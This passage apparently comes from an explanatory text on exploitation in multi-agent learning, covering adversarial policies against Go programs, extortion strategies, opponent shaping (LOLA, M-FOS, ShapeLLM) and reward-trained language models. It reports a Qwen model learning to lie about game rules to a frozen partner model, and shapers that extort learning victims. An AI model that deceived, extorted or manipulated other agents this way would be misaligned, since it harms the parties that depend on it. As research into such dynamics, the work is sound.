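Retaliation can also keep an attacker aggressive. In the invented payoff table for Gathering, a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one scores 30. If it becomes aggressive too, its score rises to 60 and the original attacker's falls from 140 to 60. But the attacker would score only 30 if it then became peaceful on its own, so it does better by staying aggressive. Retaliation gives the attacker a reason to stop only if it ends when the attacks end. Such conditional retaliation is a form of reciprocity, and is just as hard to learn as other forms.

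Victims can also learn to escape, in which case the premise no longer holds. In the earlier foraging example, the five-step attack was worthwhile only if more than about 23% of attempts succeeded, so it would not be worthwhile against a rival that learned to dodge four out of five. In Gathering, agents with a larger experience store fired less, which Leibo and colleagues attributed to better dodging.

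Beam use rarely fell during training, which suggests that targets seldom learned to dodge well enough to make firing pointless. The evidence is indirect because both agents were learning at once, so more firing could mean that the target fought back, that it failed to escape, or that the attacker's aim improved.

### Habits that outlast their reasons

Psychologists distinguish habitual control, in which past reward has made an action likely in a given situation, from goal-directed control, in which the animal chooses an action for its expected outcome. They can test for the difference by training a rat to press a lever for food, making the food unpleasant to it away from the lever, and then returning it to the lever without delivering any food. The rat's behaviour was goal-directed if it presses much less from the start, and habitual if it goes on pressing as before.

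Q-learning resembles habitual control, and Leibo and colleagues interpreted their model as covering only cooperative behaviour that arises "by habit". A Q-learner, like the forager that learned to shove, has to experience a change before it adjusts to it.

How long exploitation persists depends on which of the agent's reward estimates is wrong. Suppose an agent meets new partners that see its move and copy it within the same encounter, so cooperating now earns 3 and defecting earns 1. The agent updates its estimates by a tenth of the error each time and gives no weight to rewards from later encounters.

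If the agent previously exploited unconditional cooperators, it starts with estimates of 4 for defecting and 3 for cooperating. Each defection now earns less than the agent's estimate, and after four defections that estimate has fallen to about 2.97. The agent then begins to cooperate, because its estimate for cooperating is now higher.

If the learner previously encountered only agents that always defect, it starts with estimates of 1 for defecting and 0 for cooperating. Defecting still earns exactly 1, so its estimates don't change while it defects. It has to cooperate four times by chance before its estimate for cooperating rises above 1, so without random actions it never stops defecting. If it acts randomly in 10% of encounters, and half of those actions are cooperation, this takes about 80 encounters on average.

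A profitable habit of exploitation can therefore be easier to unlearn than defection learned among defectors. When the world changes, an exploitative agent earns less than it expects, whereas an agent that learned to defect among defectors doesn't gather the evidence against defecting because it keeps defecting. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso similarly explain that their sellers' prices stay high because the sellers stop trying deviations that would have been profitable as random exploration fades during training.

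Calvano and colleagues found that old habits persisted briefly when they gave trained sellers new rivals. The researchers turned off random exploration but let the sellers keep learning. At first the sellers kept trying prices that had worked with their old partners, and their share of the possible extra profit fell from 85% to about 20%. They then adapted and recovered much of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time.

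This evidence concerns coordinated pricing, however, and may not apply to habits such as shoving a rival or firing at it. A closer test would train an agent to exploit one kind of partner, change the partner or the payoff, and record how long the behaviour lasted, once with learning on and once with it off.

### Three senses of persistence

Saying that exploitation persists could mean that it is stable under continued training, that it carries over to new partners, or that it continues after the reward is removed. Each of these claims requires different evidence.

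The beam-use results from Gathering are evidence that exploitative behaviour is stable under continued training. The agents still took random actions 10% of the time at the end of training, so their aggression did not last merely because they had stopped exploring. But an agent that briefly stops firing because of an occasional random action does not learn what would happen if both agents stopped fighting for good.

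The pricing results show that a habit agents learn together can transfer poorly to new partners. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso measured prices on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. Sellers averaged 0.67 with the partners they had trained with, but only 0.13 when they were paired with sellers from different training runs and learning was kept off.

*Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn, 2022) had found a similar collapse using a grid of 20 prices. Even sellers that had settled on the same high price in separate runs could fail to collude with each other, because they had learned different responses to other prices. Sellers that could see only their own previous price had to learn simpler patterns. In the settings where these sellers learned to charge high prices, they kept doing so with new partners.

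A simple habit may transfer to new partners more easily than one that depends on a partner's particular responses. A forager that shoves the nearest rival, for example, succeeds with any rival that moves when shoved. Shoving should therefore transfer more easily than collusion, but the pricing experiments do not test this.

The undercutting of the scripted rival does not necessarily show a transferable habit of exploitation either. Training had concentrated on a narrow range of prices, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso describe the sellers' behaviour outside that range as effectively untrained. Some of the undercutting may therefore have been arbitrary.

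Changing the payoffs is a step towards testing whether exploitative behaviour survives without the reward. When Eschenbaum and colleagues paired sellers that had stopped learning with rivals whose costs differed from those in training, the study's index of collusion fell by 72% on average. Further learning could restore collusion, but slowly. The sellers still earned profits throughout, so the experiment did not remove the reward.

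If the reward disappears completely, the effect on behaviour depends on the learning rule. A frozen policy behaves as before because it no longer learns from reward. A Q-learner with estimates of 4 for defecting and 3 for cooperating, and the same step size of a tenth, would defect three more times before trying cooperation, then alternate between the two as both estimates fell towards zero.

REINFORCE multiplies each update by the return, so if every return is zero, the policy does not change. Subtracting a baseline adds some random drift but does not favour either action on average. Such an agent unlearns exploitation only if some other behaviour earns more.

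## Exploiting another agent's mistakes and its learning

A policy that has stopped learning makes the same mistakes in every game, so an opponent that finds one can keep exploiting it. A policy that is still learning may correct its mistakes, but it learns from what other agents do to it, so they can influence what it learns.

### Beating a fixed policy

Suppose a player of rock-paper-scissors plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. A win earns 1 and a loss −1. An opponent that always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average of 0.25 per round. But constant paper is a worse policy than the one it beats, because anyone who switches to scissors beats it every time.

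The earlier formula for exploitability compares what the other agent's best response would earn with what that agent earns now. In a two-player zero-sum game, researchers usually compare it with the value of the game, which is what that agent would earn if both sides played perfectly. That value is 0 here, so the exploitability of the rock-heavy player is 0.25 and that of constant paper is 1. A player that chooses evenly among the three moves has an exploitability of 0, but it also gains nothing from the rock-heavy player. An agent can compromise by playing paper in a share s of rounds and choosing evenly in the rest. It then earns 0.25s against the rock-heavy player but has an exploitability of s.

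When a game is too large for such calculations, researchers can freeze the victim's policy and train an adversary to beat it. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) discusses several methods of this kind. The adversary's winnings are only a lower bound on how exploitable the victim is, since a better adversary might win more.

Adam Gleave and colleagues demonstrated such adversarial policies in 2020 with simulated humanoid robots that had learned to compete by self-play. In one game, a runner had to get past a blocker. The adversarial blocker learned to collapse on the ground in odd postures instead of tackling the runner, and the runner often fell over without any contact. The runner did better when the researchers hid the blocker's position from it, which suggests that seeing the unfamiliar postures had disrupted its control of its body.

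Much stronger players have similar weaknesses. KataGo, a Go program that also trains by self-play, ordinarily plays well above human level. The world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, won a match against it in July 2026 with a two-stone handicap in his favour, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). Yet *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an adversary that won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo, even though amateurs can easily defeat the adversary. It lures KataGo into forming a ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures the whole ring before KataGo reacts to the danger. One of the paper's authors learned to do this and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

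In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tried to remove the weakness. In one defence, they alternated nine times between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo. The final program reliably beat the adversaries from earlier rounds. But a new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move.

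More search reduced that attack's success rate to 4% at 4,096 positions per move, according to *Iterated adversarial training*, a web page with sample games from the project. It helped less against the adversary from the last round, which still won 42% of games at 65,536 positions per move. Replacing KataGo's neural network with one of a different design did not remove the weakness either. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because an opponent with the same weakness never exploits it.

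As in chess, beating a Go program this way within the rules is not exploitation if the baseline is competent play. But the method needs only a victim with a fixed policy and a reward for the adversary, so it could also find weaknesses in a negotiator or a trading program.

### Committing before the other agent learns

If the victim is still learning, an agent can choose its behaviour based on how the victim will eventually respond. Michael Littman and Peter Stone described a simple strategy of this kind in 2001 and called it Bully. For each of its own actions, a Bully player works out the other player's best response. It then always plays the action that earns it the most when met with its best response, and waits for the other player to learn that response.

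In Chicken, a learner that faces a constant cooperator learns to defect, and the cooperator gets a payoff of 1. If it faces a constant defector, it learns to cooperate, like the victim in the earlier example, and the defector gets 4. Bully therefore always defects.

The same rule is harmless in Stag Hunt. A learner's best response to constant cooperation is to cooperate, so Bully cooperates and both players earn 4. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the rule gains Bully nothing, because the learner defects whatever Bully does and both players earn 1. An agent can gain more from a learner in that game only by making its own behaviour depend on the learner's.

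### Extortion

Suppose an agent in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates with probability 0.6 after the other player has cooperated, and never after the other has defected. Payoffs are again 4, 3, 1 and 0. If the other player cooperates in a fraction y of all rounds, the agent cooperates in 0.6y of them in the long run, however the other player spaces its cooperation. Both players would earn 1 if they always defected. Each player loses 1 whenever it cooperates and gains 3 whenever the other does, so their average payoffs are

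agent: 1 − 0.6y + 3y = 1 + 2.4y

other player: 1 − y + 3 × 0.6y = 1 + 0.8y

The other player earns more the more it cooperates. If it maximises its own reward, it ends up cooperating fully, and then it gets 1.8 and the agent gets 3.4. Whatever y is, the agent's surplus over mutual defection is exactly three times the other player's.

This is extortion as William Press and Freeman Dyson defined it in 2012. They proved that a player who remembers only the last round can force the two players' long-run payoffs into a fixed linear relation, and that the other player cannot escape it by remembering more rounds. Such strategies are called zero-determinant strategies because the proof works by making a certain determinant equal zero. Several strategies can enforce the same relation. For example, an agent also takes three quarters of the total surplus if it cooperates with probability 0.8 after mutual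 cooperation, 0.5 after cooperating with a defector, 0.3 after defecting on a cooperator, and never after mutual defection.

Whether extortion counts as exploitation depends on the baseline. If the agent had played tit-for-tat, a reward-following partner would also have learned to cooperate, and both would have earned 3. Compared with that, extortion earns the agent 0.4 more and its partner 1.2 less, and the agent's gain comes entirely from the partner's cooperation. But if the baseline is constant defection, which earns both players 1, the partner benefits from being extorted.

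An extortioner's greed depends on r, the probability that it cooperates after the victim cooperates. It still never cooperates after a defection. Suppose, for example, that the victim starts by always defecting. The slope of its payoff with respect to its probability of cooperating is 3r − 1, and after each batch of games it raises that probability by a tenth of the slope.

| r | Extortioner's payoff once the victim fully cooperates | Victim's payoff | Updates until the victim fully cooperates |
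|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (tit-for-tat) | 3.0 | 3.0 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 8 |
| 0.6 | 3.4 | 1.8 | 13 |
| 0.4 | 3.6 | 1.2 | 50 |
| 0.3 | – | – | never |

A greedier extortioner eventually earns more but takes longer to do so, because the victim gains less from each step towards cooperation. At one third or below, the same threshold as for reciprocity earlier, the victim never starts cooperating. The earnings of an extortioner of this kind can therefore approach about 3.67 but not exceed it, while the victim earns barely more than 1.

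### How a learner can look one step ahead

Press and Dyson derived their strategies with algebra, but an ordinary independent learner is unlikely to find one because it updates as if its partner's behaviour were fixed. Against a partner with a fixed y, returning less cooperation always increases the learner's reward, so the learner lowers r until it never cooperates.

Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, or LOLA, is the method with which Foerster and colleagues obtained tit-for-tat. A LOLA agent predicts the partner's next learning step and adjusts its own policy to make that step more favourable to itself. If each agent has a single adjustable number, θ₁ or θ₂, agent 1's update is

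θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ [ ∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η × ∂V₁/∂θ₂ × ∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂ ]

where δ is agent 1's step size and η is the partner's. An independent learner uses only ∂V₁/∂θ₁, the slope of its own return. The rest is the look-ahead term. It multiplies the benefit to agent 1 of a change in its partner's policy by the influence that agent 1 has over the direction of that change.

In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma the look-ahead term is zero. The partner's payoff falls by 1 per unit of its own cooperation whatever agent 1 does, so agent 1 has no influence over what it learns. In the repeated game agent 1 does have influence. Let θ₁ be r, and let θ₂ be the partner's probability of cooperating, y. Then V₁ = 1 + (3 − r)y and V₂ = 1 + (3r − 1)y, and the bracket becomes

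−y + η × (3 − r) × 3

With r and y both at 0.5 and η at 0.1, the agent's own slope is −0.5 and the look-ahead term is +0.75. An independent learner would return less cooperation, but the LOLA agent returns more because the extra reciprocity will teach its partner to cooperate. Once the partner is cooperative, at y = 1 and r = 0.6, the two terms are −1 and +0.72, so the LOLA agent begins to return less. The look-ahead term makes the agent reciprocate to gain its partner's cooperation, and the agent has no reason to continue once it has that cooperation.

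Foerster and colleagues used payoffs of 0 for defecting on a cooperator, −1 for mutual cooperation, −2 for mutual defection and −3 for cooperating with a defector. Against an independent learner, LOLA averaged −1.28 and its partner −1.54. LOLA did better than its partner, but both did better than two independent learners, which averaged −1.99. If the baseline is mutual cooperation at −1, LOLA did not exploit its partner, because LOLA itself earned less than that.

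The update requires agent 1 to know the partner's policy and how the partner learns. Foerster and colleagues also tested agents that had to estimate the partner's policy from its behaviour. They used the Coin Game, in which two agents, one red and one blue, collect red and blue coins on a small grid. An agent gets 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. LOLA agents took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time when they could read each other's policies, and about 60% of the time when they had to estimate them.

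LOLA also assumes that its partner is an ordinary learner, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022), which proposes a consistent version of the method, describes such agents as "arrogant" because each expects to shape the other without being shaped in return. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) gives a similar diagnosis, in which each agent presses ahead expecting the other to give way.

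When two agents try to exploit each other's learning, both can do badly. In the game of Chicken in Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, a player that drove straight while its opponent swerved gained 1 and the opponent lost 1, but if they collided, each lost 100. After a single update, a LOLA agent usually committed to driving straight. It averaged 0.94 per round against an independent learner, but two LOLA agents averaged −85.96 each, so they collided in about 86% of rounds.

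### Treating the victim's learning as a game

LOLA plans for the partner's next update, but an agent may need to cooperate through many updates before it gains anything. Lu and colleagues addressed this with model-free opponent shaping, or M-FOS, which turns the victim's whole course of learning into a game of its own. It works like this:

1. A victim starts with a random policy.
2. The shaper chooses a policy for itself, and the two play one full episode of the ordinary game.
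3. The victim updates its policy by its own learning rule.
4. The shaper sees the resulting policies and chooses its policy for the next episode. In the simple games this cycle repeats 100 times.
5. The shaper then updates its way of choosing policies, according to its total reward over all 100 episodes, and starts again with a new victim.

In this larger game, the victim's learning is part of how the environment responds. The shaper can therefore use ordinary reinforcement learning to learn by trial and error how to steer it, without access to the victim's learning rule. The shaper still maximises only its own reward, but over a period long enough to include the victim's learning.

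Lu and colleagues used the same Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs as Foerster and colleagues, so mutual cooperation earns −1 and mutual defection −2:

| Pairing | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Two independent learners | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA and an independent learner | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| M-FOS and an independent learner | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| M-FOS and LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| Two M-FOS agents | −1.01 | −1.01 |

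The independent learner would have earned at least −2 by always defecting, but M-FOS left it with less than that, which no fixed extortion strategy could do. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the learner became cooperative, then switched back and forth between an extortion-like policy and plain defection. The two averages imply that the learner cooperated in about 95% of rounds and M-FOS in about 40%.

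A simplified version with the 4-3-1-0 payoffs shows why switching can hold a victim below what it could guarantee itself. As in the table on extortion, the victim moves its probability of cooperating by a tenth of its payoff's slope. The slope is −1 while the shaper defects and +2 while the shaper plays tit-for-tat. The shaper can therefore defect for two episodes and repair the damage in one:

| Episode | Shaper's policy | Victim's cooperation | Shaper earns | Victim earns |
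|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | always defect | 100% | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | always defect | 90% | 3.7 | 0.1 |
| 3 | tit-for-tat | 80% | 2.6 | 2.6 |

After the third episode the victim is back at full cooperation and the cycle can start again. The shaper averages about 3.4 and the victim 0.9, which is less than the 1 it would get by always defecting. Each update improves the victim's policy against what the shaper has just done, but by then the shaper has changed its own policy.

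Lu and colleagues tested this explanation with a victim that could see M-FOS's next policy and work out its best response before playing. M-FOS could no longer exploit the victim's delay, and its average reward fell from −0.51 against the slower learner to −0.71. But it could still extort the victim, using a policy close to a zero-determinant extortion strategy.

M-FOS's victory over LOLA is less secure. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS with two optimisation methods and reported the better result for each opponent. Only the genetic algorithm, which keeps and mutates the best of many candidate policies, produced a policy that exploited LOLA. With PPO, M-FOS and LOLA scored almost the same, at −1.03 and −1.02.

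In Chicken, the outcome between M-FOS and LOLA depended on which agent could commit first. When M-FOS had to start from a random policy, LOLA drove straight after its first update and earned 0.87, while M-FOS earned −0.94. When M-FOS could choose its starting policy, it earned 0.5 and LOLA earned −1.5. Bully likewise works only if the other agent adapts to it.

M-FOS also exploited its opponent in the Coin Game, where it could observe only the effects of the opponent's play. It scored 44 against an ordinary PPO learner, which scored −25. Two PPO learners playing each other scored about 4 each.

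The shaper must remember what the victim did in earlier episodes. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) shows this with Matching Pennies, the game used earlier to illustrate power, in which the winner takes 1 point from the loser. A shaper whose memory lasted across episodes won 0.9 points per round, while one that remembered only a single step won nothing, because the victim could switch to random play between episodes. The paper's method, SHAPER, replaces M-FOS's separate levels with a single network whose memory persists while the victim learns.

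### Shaping between language models

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) adapted opponent shaping to language models with a method called ShapeLLM. Both players were copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, and each chose an action every round by producing a single letter. The payoffs were 4, 3, 1 and 0.

The two models' training differed mainly in its timing. A trial consisted of five parallel games, each with five episodes of 20 rounds. The victim saw only the last round's moves, and PPO updated it after every episode. The shaper also saw a running count of how often each pair of moves had occurred so far in the trial, and PPO updated it only at the end of the trial, using its total reward. The shaper was therefore trained to maximise its reward against a victim that changed after every episode, although it never saw the victim's parameters or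 updates.

After training, each pair played 100 more games. The table gives average points per round over five training runs, or over ten runs for the pair of ordinary learners in Chicken.

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Its victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching Pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken (payoffs 3, 2, 1 and −5) | 2.00 each on average | 2.98 | 1.01 |

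In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the shaper earned more than 3.67, the upper limit for extortion. The two players' average payoffs imply that the victim cooperated in over 99% of rounds and the shaper in about 3%. When two ordinary learners played Chicken, one always ended up giving way, but it could be either of them. The shaper drove straight from early in training, as Bully would, and the victim learned to swerve.

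During training on the Prisoner's Dilemma, the shaper first cut its own cooperation sharply, then held it steady, and then slowly reduced it to almost nothing. This resembles the switch from tit-for-tat to exploitation in M-FOS. However, a victim that keeps cooperating for 0.10 points a round is no longer acting in its own interest, since defecting would earn it at least 1. A likely reason is that the victim seldom tries defecting, so its updates contain little evidence that defecting would earn more points.

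Garcia Segura and colleagues tested whether the shaper's advantage came simply from having more information by giving one of two ordinary learners a count of the moves in the current episode. Both players still ended in mutual defection, with 1 point each. In Chicken, the better-informed learner seemed to benefit, earning 2.60 points to its partner's 1.38. But when the researchers changed the letters that stood for the partner's actions, which changed the partner's initial habits, the better-informed learner got 1 and its partner 3. Without shaping, the outcome therefore depended on the models' initial habits, whereas a shaper earned close to 3 against the same partner.

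The result held under several other changes. Victims that initially cooperated about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time all ended up with less than 0.1 points per round in the Prisoner's Dilemma. When the prompt presented the payoffs as a table, the shaper's average fell to 3.50 and the victim's rose to 0.53. When the prompt listed the actions in reverse order, both models began by cooperating almost always, and in some runs neither tried anything else until the researchers added a reward for varied play.

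This is good evidence that training can teach a language model to exploit another model's learning, but weaker evidence about deployed agents. The experiments used one small model, which could only choose between two letters and could not negotiate or explain itself. The researchers tested each shaper only with the partner it had trained with. The shaper also interacted with its victim repeatedly while the victim was updating its weights. A shaper could not exploit weight updates in a deployed model whose weights stay fixed while it works, although it might still influence a model that keeps notes or later trains on records of its interactions.

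### Where extortion fails

Extortion works only against an agent that adapts, and another extortioner doesn't adapt. Suppose two agents each cooperate with probability 0.6 after the other cooperates, and always defect after the other defects. If both start by cooperating, each agent's chance of cooperating falls to 60% in the next round, then 36%, then 22%, and soon both always defect and earn 1 each. An extortioner and a tit-for-tat player also end up always defecting.

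Extortion therefore does poorly in a population where successful strategies spread. Compare the extortioner with a player that uses generous tit-for-tat and forgives 40% of defections. The long-run payoffs to the player in each row are:

| | Meets an extortioner | Meets a generous player |
|---|---|---|
| **Extortioner** | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| **Generous player** | 1.5 | 3.0 |

When the two meet, the extortioner earns 2.5 and the generous player 1.5. But against either kind of partner, a generous player earns more than an extortioner would, so generosity spreads in a large population. In 2013, Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin found that, across a wide class of strategies, generous ones dominate in all but the smallest populations. In a population of two, a player's success depends only on whether it outscores its partner.

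The argument applies to agents whose success depends on their results across many partners. A learner paired with one persistent shaper is less protected, because it has no other partners from which to earn more.

People also resist extortion. Christian Hilbe, Torsten Röhl and Manfred Milinski reported in 2014 that participants in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma refused to cooperate fully with extortionate co-players, although cooperating would have earned them more money. The extortioners still earned more than the people they faced, but less than generous co-players did. In the worked example, each round in which the victim withholds cooperation lowers the victim's score by 0.8 points and the extortioner's by 2.4. If the victim does this in more than one round in six, the extortioner earns less than the 3 points it would have got from fair cooperation.

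A simple learner has no concern for fairness that would make it refuse extortion. But if the extortioner can also learn, the victim could have a selfish reason to refuse, because refusing lowers the return from extortion and may teach the extortioner to be fairer. Lu and colleagues similarly note that an agent could in principle overcome extortion by recognising that its opponent can change its policy and punishing that opponent, in which case the victim is also shaping the extortioner.

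### Shaping that produces cooperation

When two agents can shape each other, both can do well. Two M-FOS agents scored −1.01 each, having mostly learned tit-for-tat. But this result depended on how they were trained. M-FOS agents that learn against each other from the start are again just independent learners in a larger game, and their results are unstable. Lu and colleagues therefore first paired each M-FOS agent with ordinary learners, then gradually replaced these with other M-FOS agents. By the time the shapers met, each could already influence its partner to some extent, so neither was easy to exploit.

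A single shaper can also help an ordinary learner if helping earns the shaper the most. In Garcia Segura and colleagues' Stag Hunt experiments, 90% of pairs of ordinary learners settled for the poorer outcome, in which both hunt hare for 1 point each. With one shaper in the pair, every run ended with both hunting stag. The shaper again gained from its partner's learning, but the partner gained equally, and both averaged 3.96 points out of a possible 4.

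Garcia Segura and colleagues also changed the Prisoner's Dilemma so that mutual cooperation earned one player 6 points instead of 3. The other player's payoffs stayed the same, so it still had a reason to defect. Two ordinary learners still ended up defecting, for 1 point each. When the player with the extra reward was a shaper, every run reached mutual cooperation, and the ordinary learner averaged 2.86 points. Neither the extra reward nor the ability to shape was enough alone, since the same shaping method with the original reward left the ordinary learner with 0.10.

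In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) train language models to shape their partners toward cooperation. Their method, Advantage Alignment, avoids LOLA's computationally intensive calculations.

The shaper's payoff depends on which cooperative reward it gets. Garcia Segura and colleagues considered rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs. Cooperating then adds 2 points to the shaper's reward whatever its partner does. In the resulting equilibrium, the shaper cooperates and its partner defects, so the partner gets 4 points per round and the shaper's own payoff is 0.

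## Language models trained by reward in games of mixed motives

A simulated forager starts out acting at random, so its partners have no cooperation to return. A language model starts with habits learned from human writing and its developers' training, which may include cooperating and returning favours. Reward could then strengthen cooperation from the beginning, because cooperating earns reward when partners already reciprocate.

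Models differ widely in this starting point. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) ran 25 models through 38 classic games and found cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's frontier models still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, when the other player can no longer retaliate. The newest Google models cooperated until that round and then always defected. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) found that recent models kept their predecessors' bias towards cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt.

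Piche and colleagues tested what happens to such habits when each model learns from its own reward.

### Three games

Each game has two players and lasts ten rounds. The first is the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with a temptation payoff of 5 instead of 4. The prompt leaves out the game's name and labels the two actions A and B, so that a model cannot simply repeat what it has read about the game.

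In the second game, the players divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls. For each player, every item of a given kind is worth the same, either 1 or 10 points, and both players can see all the values. They simultaneously state how many of each kind they want. If their claims to one kind add up to more than ten, they receive shares in proportion to their claims.

Suppose hats are worth 10 to the first player and 1 to the second, books are the reverse, and balls are worth 1 to both. If each player claims only the items it values more and half the balls, each gets 105 points. If both claim everything, each gets 60. If only one claims everything, it gets about 112 and the other about 53.

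The third game, Trust-and-Split, adds private information and messages. Each player receives a hidden hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the two divide ten coins. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each player sends one free-text message, then both make their claims, and the game reveals the hands and claims to both players.

Honest players can give every coin to whoever holds the winning hand. That player scores 100 points and the other scores nothing, so each averages 50 over many rounds. If both players claim everything, they get five coins each, worth 50 points to one and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5. A player with the losing hand that claims everything instead of nothing therefore gains 5 points and lowers its partner's score by 50. As in the Prisoner's Dilemma calculation, an independent learner's update includes its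 own gain but not its partner's loss.

### The drift to greedy play

Piche and colleagues trained the models with group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, a policy-gradient method that developers often use for language models. It works like REINFORCE with a baseline, except that the baseline comes from a group of attempts at the same prompt. In a conversation, the attempts soon diverge and no longer share a prompt. The researchers therefore ran several complete games from the same random seed, so that every game in the group had the same hands or item values. An agent's advantage in a given round is then

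its return from that round on − its average return from that round on in the group's other games

Suppose an agent plays four games and scores 300, 260, 250 and 240 points from some round onwards. Its advantage in the first game is its score minus the average of the other three, or 300 − 250 = 50. The update makes everything the agent wrote in that round of the first game more likely, in proportion to this advantage. Both players were copies of one model, but each copy's update used only its own reward.

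The models came from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and had 4 to 8 billion parameters. All of them ended up with the payoffs of greedy play in all three games. In the item-splitting game, they learned to claim as much as possible of every item, including those worth more to their partner.

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the only game in which every model clearly lost cooperation it had at the start. In the other two games, Qwen models briefly earned more than greedy play yields, then fell back to greedy play. Llama and Gemma models started with low rewards and went straight to greedy play.

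Discounting of future rewards does not explain the drift, because the discount factor in the Prisoner's Dilemma was 0.9, above the two thirds required for tit-for-tat to sustain cooperation with these payoffs. A known last round does not explain it either, since Piche and colleagues saw no difference when the number of rounds was random.

To see what greedy agents do to cooperative ones, the researchers trained a second set of agents on the sum of both players' rewards. The average payoffs per round in Trust-and-Split, with the row player's first, were:

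| | Partner is cooperative | Partner is greedy |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperative** | 49.9, 49.9 | 17.5, 50.6 |
| **Greedy** | 50.6, 17.5 | 27.5, 27.5 |

If the cooperative policy is the baseline, the greedy agent exploits its partner, but it gains only 0.7 points per round while the cooperator loses 32.4. The motive to defect is almost entirely fear of a greedy partner, since a cooperator that expects one can gain 10 points by turning greedy too.

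The cooperators also earned only 17.5 points against a greedy partner, when they could have earned 25 by claiming every coin with the winning hand and none with the losing hand. They must therefore sometimes have given up coins that they valued more than their partner did.

Two features of the games favour greed. The prompt for the item-splitting game told each model to maximise its own total points, so greedy play also followed the instructions. Under the proportional rule, a player that claims everything always gets something, whereas in most real bargaining the other side can refuse to make a deal.

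### Learning to mislead a fixed partner

When two greedy learners played Trust-and-Split, they told each other the truth about their hands and then each claimed all the coins. Lying would have gained them nothing, because their partner was going to claim everything anyway.

Piche and colleagues then trained Qwen 2.5 7B against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI whose weights were frozen and whose claims did depend on the messages. Averaged over three runs, the learner did badly at first. After about 50 training steps it began to gain at its partner's expense, and the gap widened from there.

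The learner sometimes misstated the rules to get more coins. When its partner, GPT-OSS-120B, held rock and the learner held scissors, the learner might write that scissors beat rock, which would mean that the learner valued the coins more and its partner should claim less. GPT-OSS-120B accepted such messages. In one published example, it reasoned only about the arithmetic and did not consider whether the message might be false. If the partner then claims nothing, the learner gets ten coins that are worth 10 points in total to it but would have been worth 100 to the partner.

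A frozen partner cannot learn from being misled, so the experiment resembles the attacks on KataGo. GPT-OSS-120B was also running at low reasoning effort, and might have checked the claim with more. In a single run against GPT-5 Nano, also at low effort, the same kind of exploitation began after about 150 steps, even though GPT-5 Nano had been the least cooperative model in Affonso's games.

Telling a model to deceive, without training it, seems to achieve less. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had language-model agents write programs to play the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game and revise them over ten rounds. Agents told to deceive when it helped did not substantially outscore their opponents. However, those opponents could read the deceiver's previous program, and GPT-OSS-120B could not read a set of neural network weights in the same way.

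### Advantage Alignment

The remedy that Piche and colleagues tested is Advantage Alignment, which Duque and colleagues had designed for small networks. Unlike LOLA, whose computing cost grows with the square of the number of parameters, this form of opponent shaping is cheap enough for language models. It changes only the number by which the policy gradient multiplies each round's update. For agent 1 in round t, that number is

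Cₜ = A¹ₜ + βγ × A²ₜ × Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A¹ₖ (summed over all earlier rounds k)

- A¹ₜ is agent 1's own advantage in round t. Ordinary GRPO uses this term alone.
- A²ₜ is the partner's advantage in the same round, which is positive if agent 1's conduct left the partner better off than usual.
- The sum adds up agent 1's advantages in earlier rounds, with recent rounds counting more. It is positive if the agent has been doing better than usual.
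- β sets the strength of the added term, and γ is the discount factor.

The update thus includes the partner's interest, but the sign of its weight depends on how well agent 1 has fared so far. Suppose β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, and cooperating now has an advantage of −1 for agent 1 and +3 for its partner. If agent 1's advantage in the only previous round was +2, the discounted sum of its past advantages is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and cooperating gets −1 + 0.45 × 3 × 1.8 = +1.43. If the previous advantage was −2, the sum is −1.8, and cooperating gets −3.43.

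| Action now | Own advantage | Partner's advantage | Cₜ after a good round (+2) | Cₜ after a bad round (−2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | −1 | +3 | +1.43 | −3.43 |
| Defect | +1 | −3 | −1.43 | +3.43 |

Training therefore strengthens cooperation after good rounds and defection after bad ones, which amounts to reciprocity. The formula is derived from the assumption that the partner chooses an action more often the more reward it expects from that action. If agent 1 reliably treats the partner well after rounds in which the partner treated it well, the partner has a selfish reason to treat agent 1 well again.

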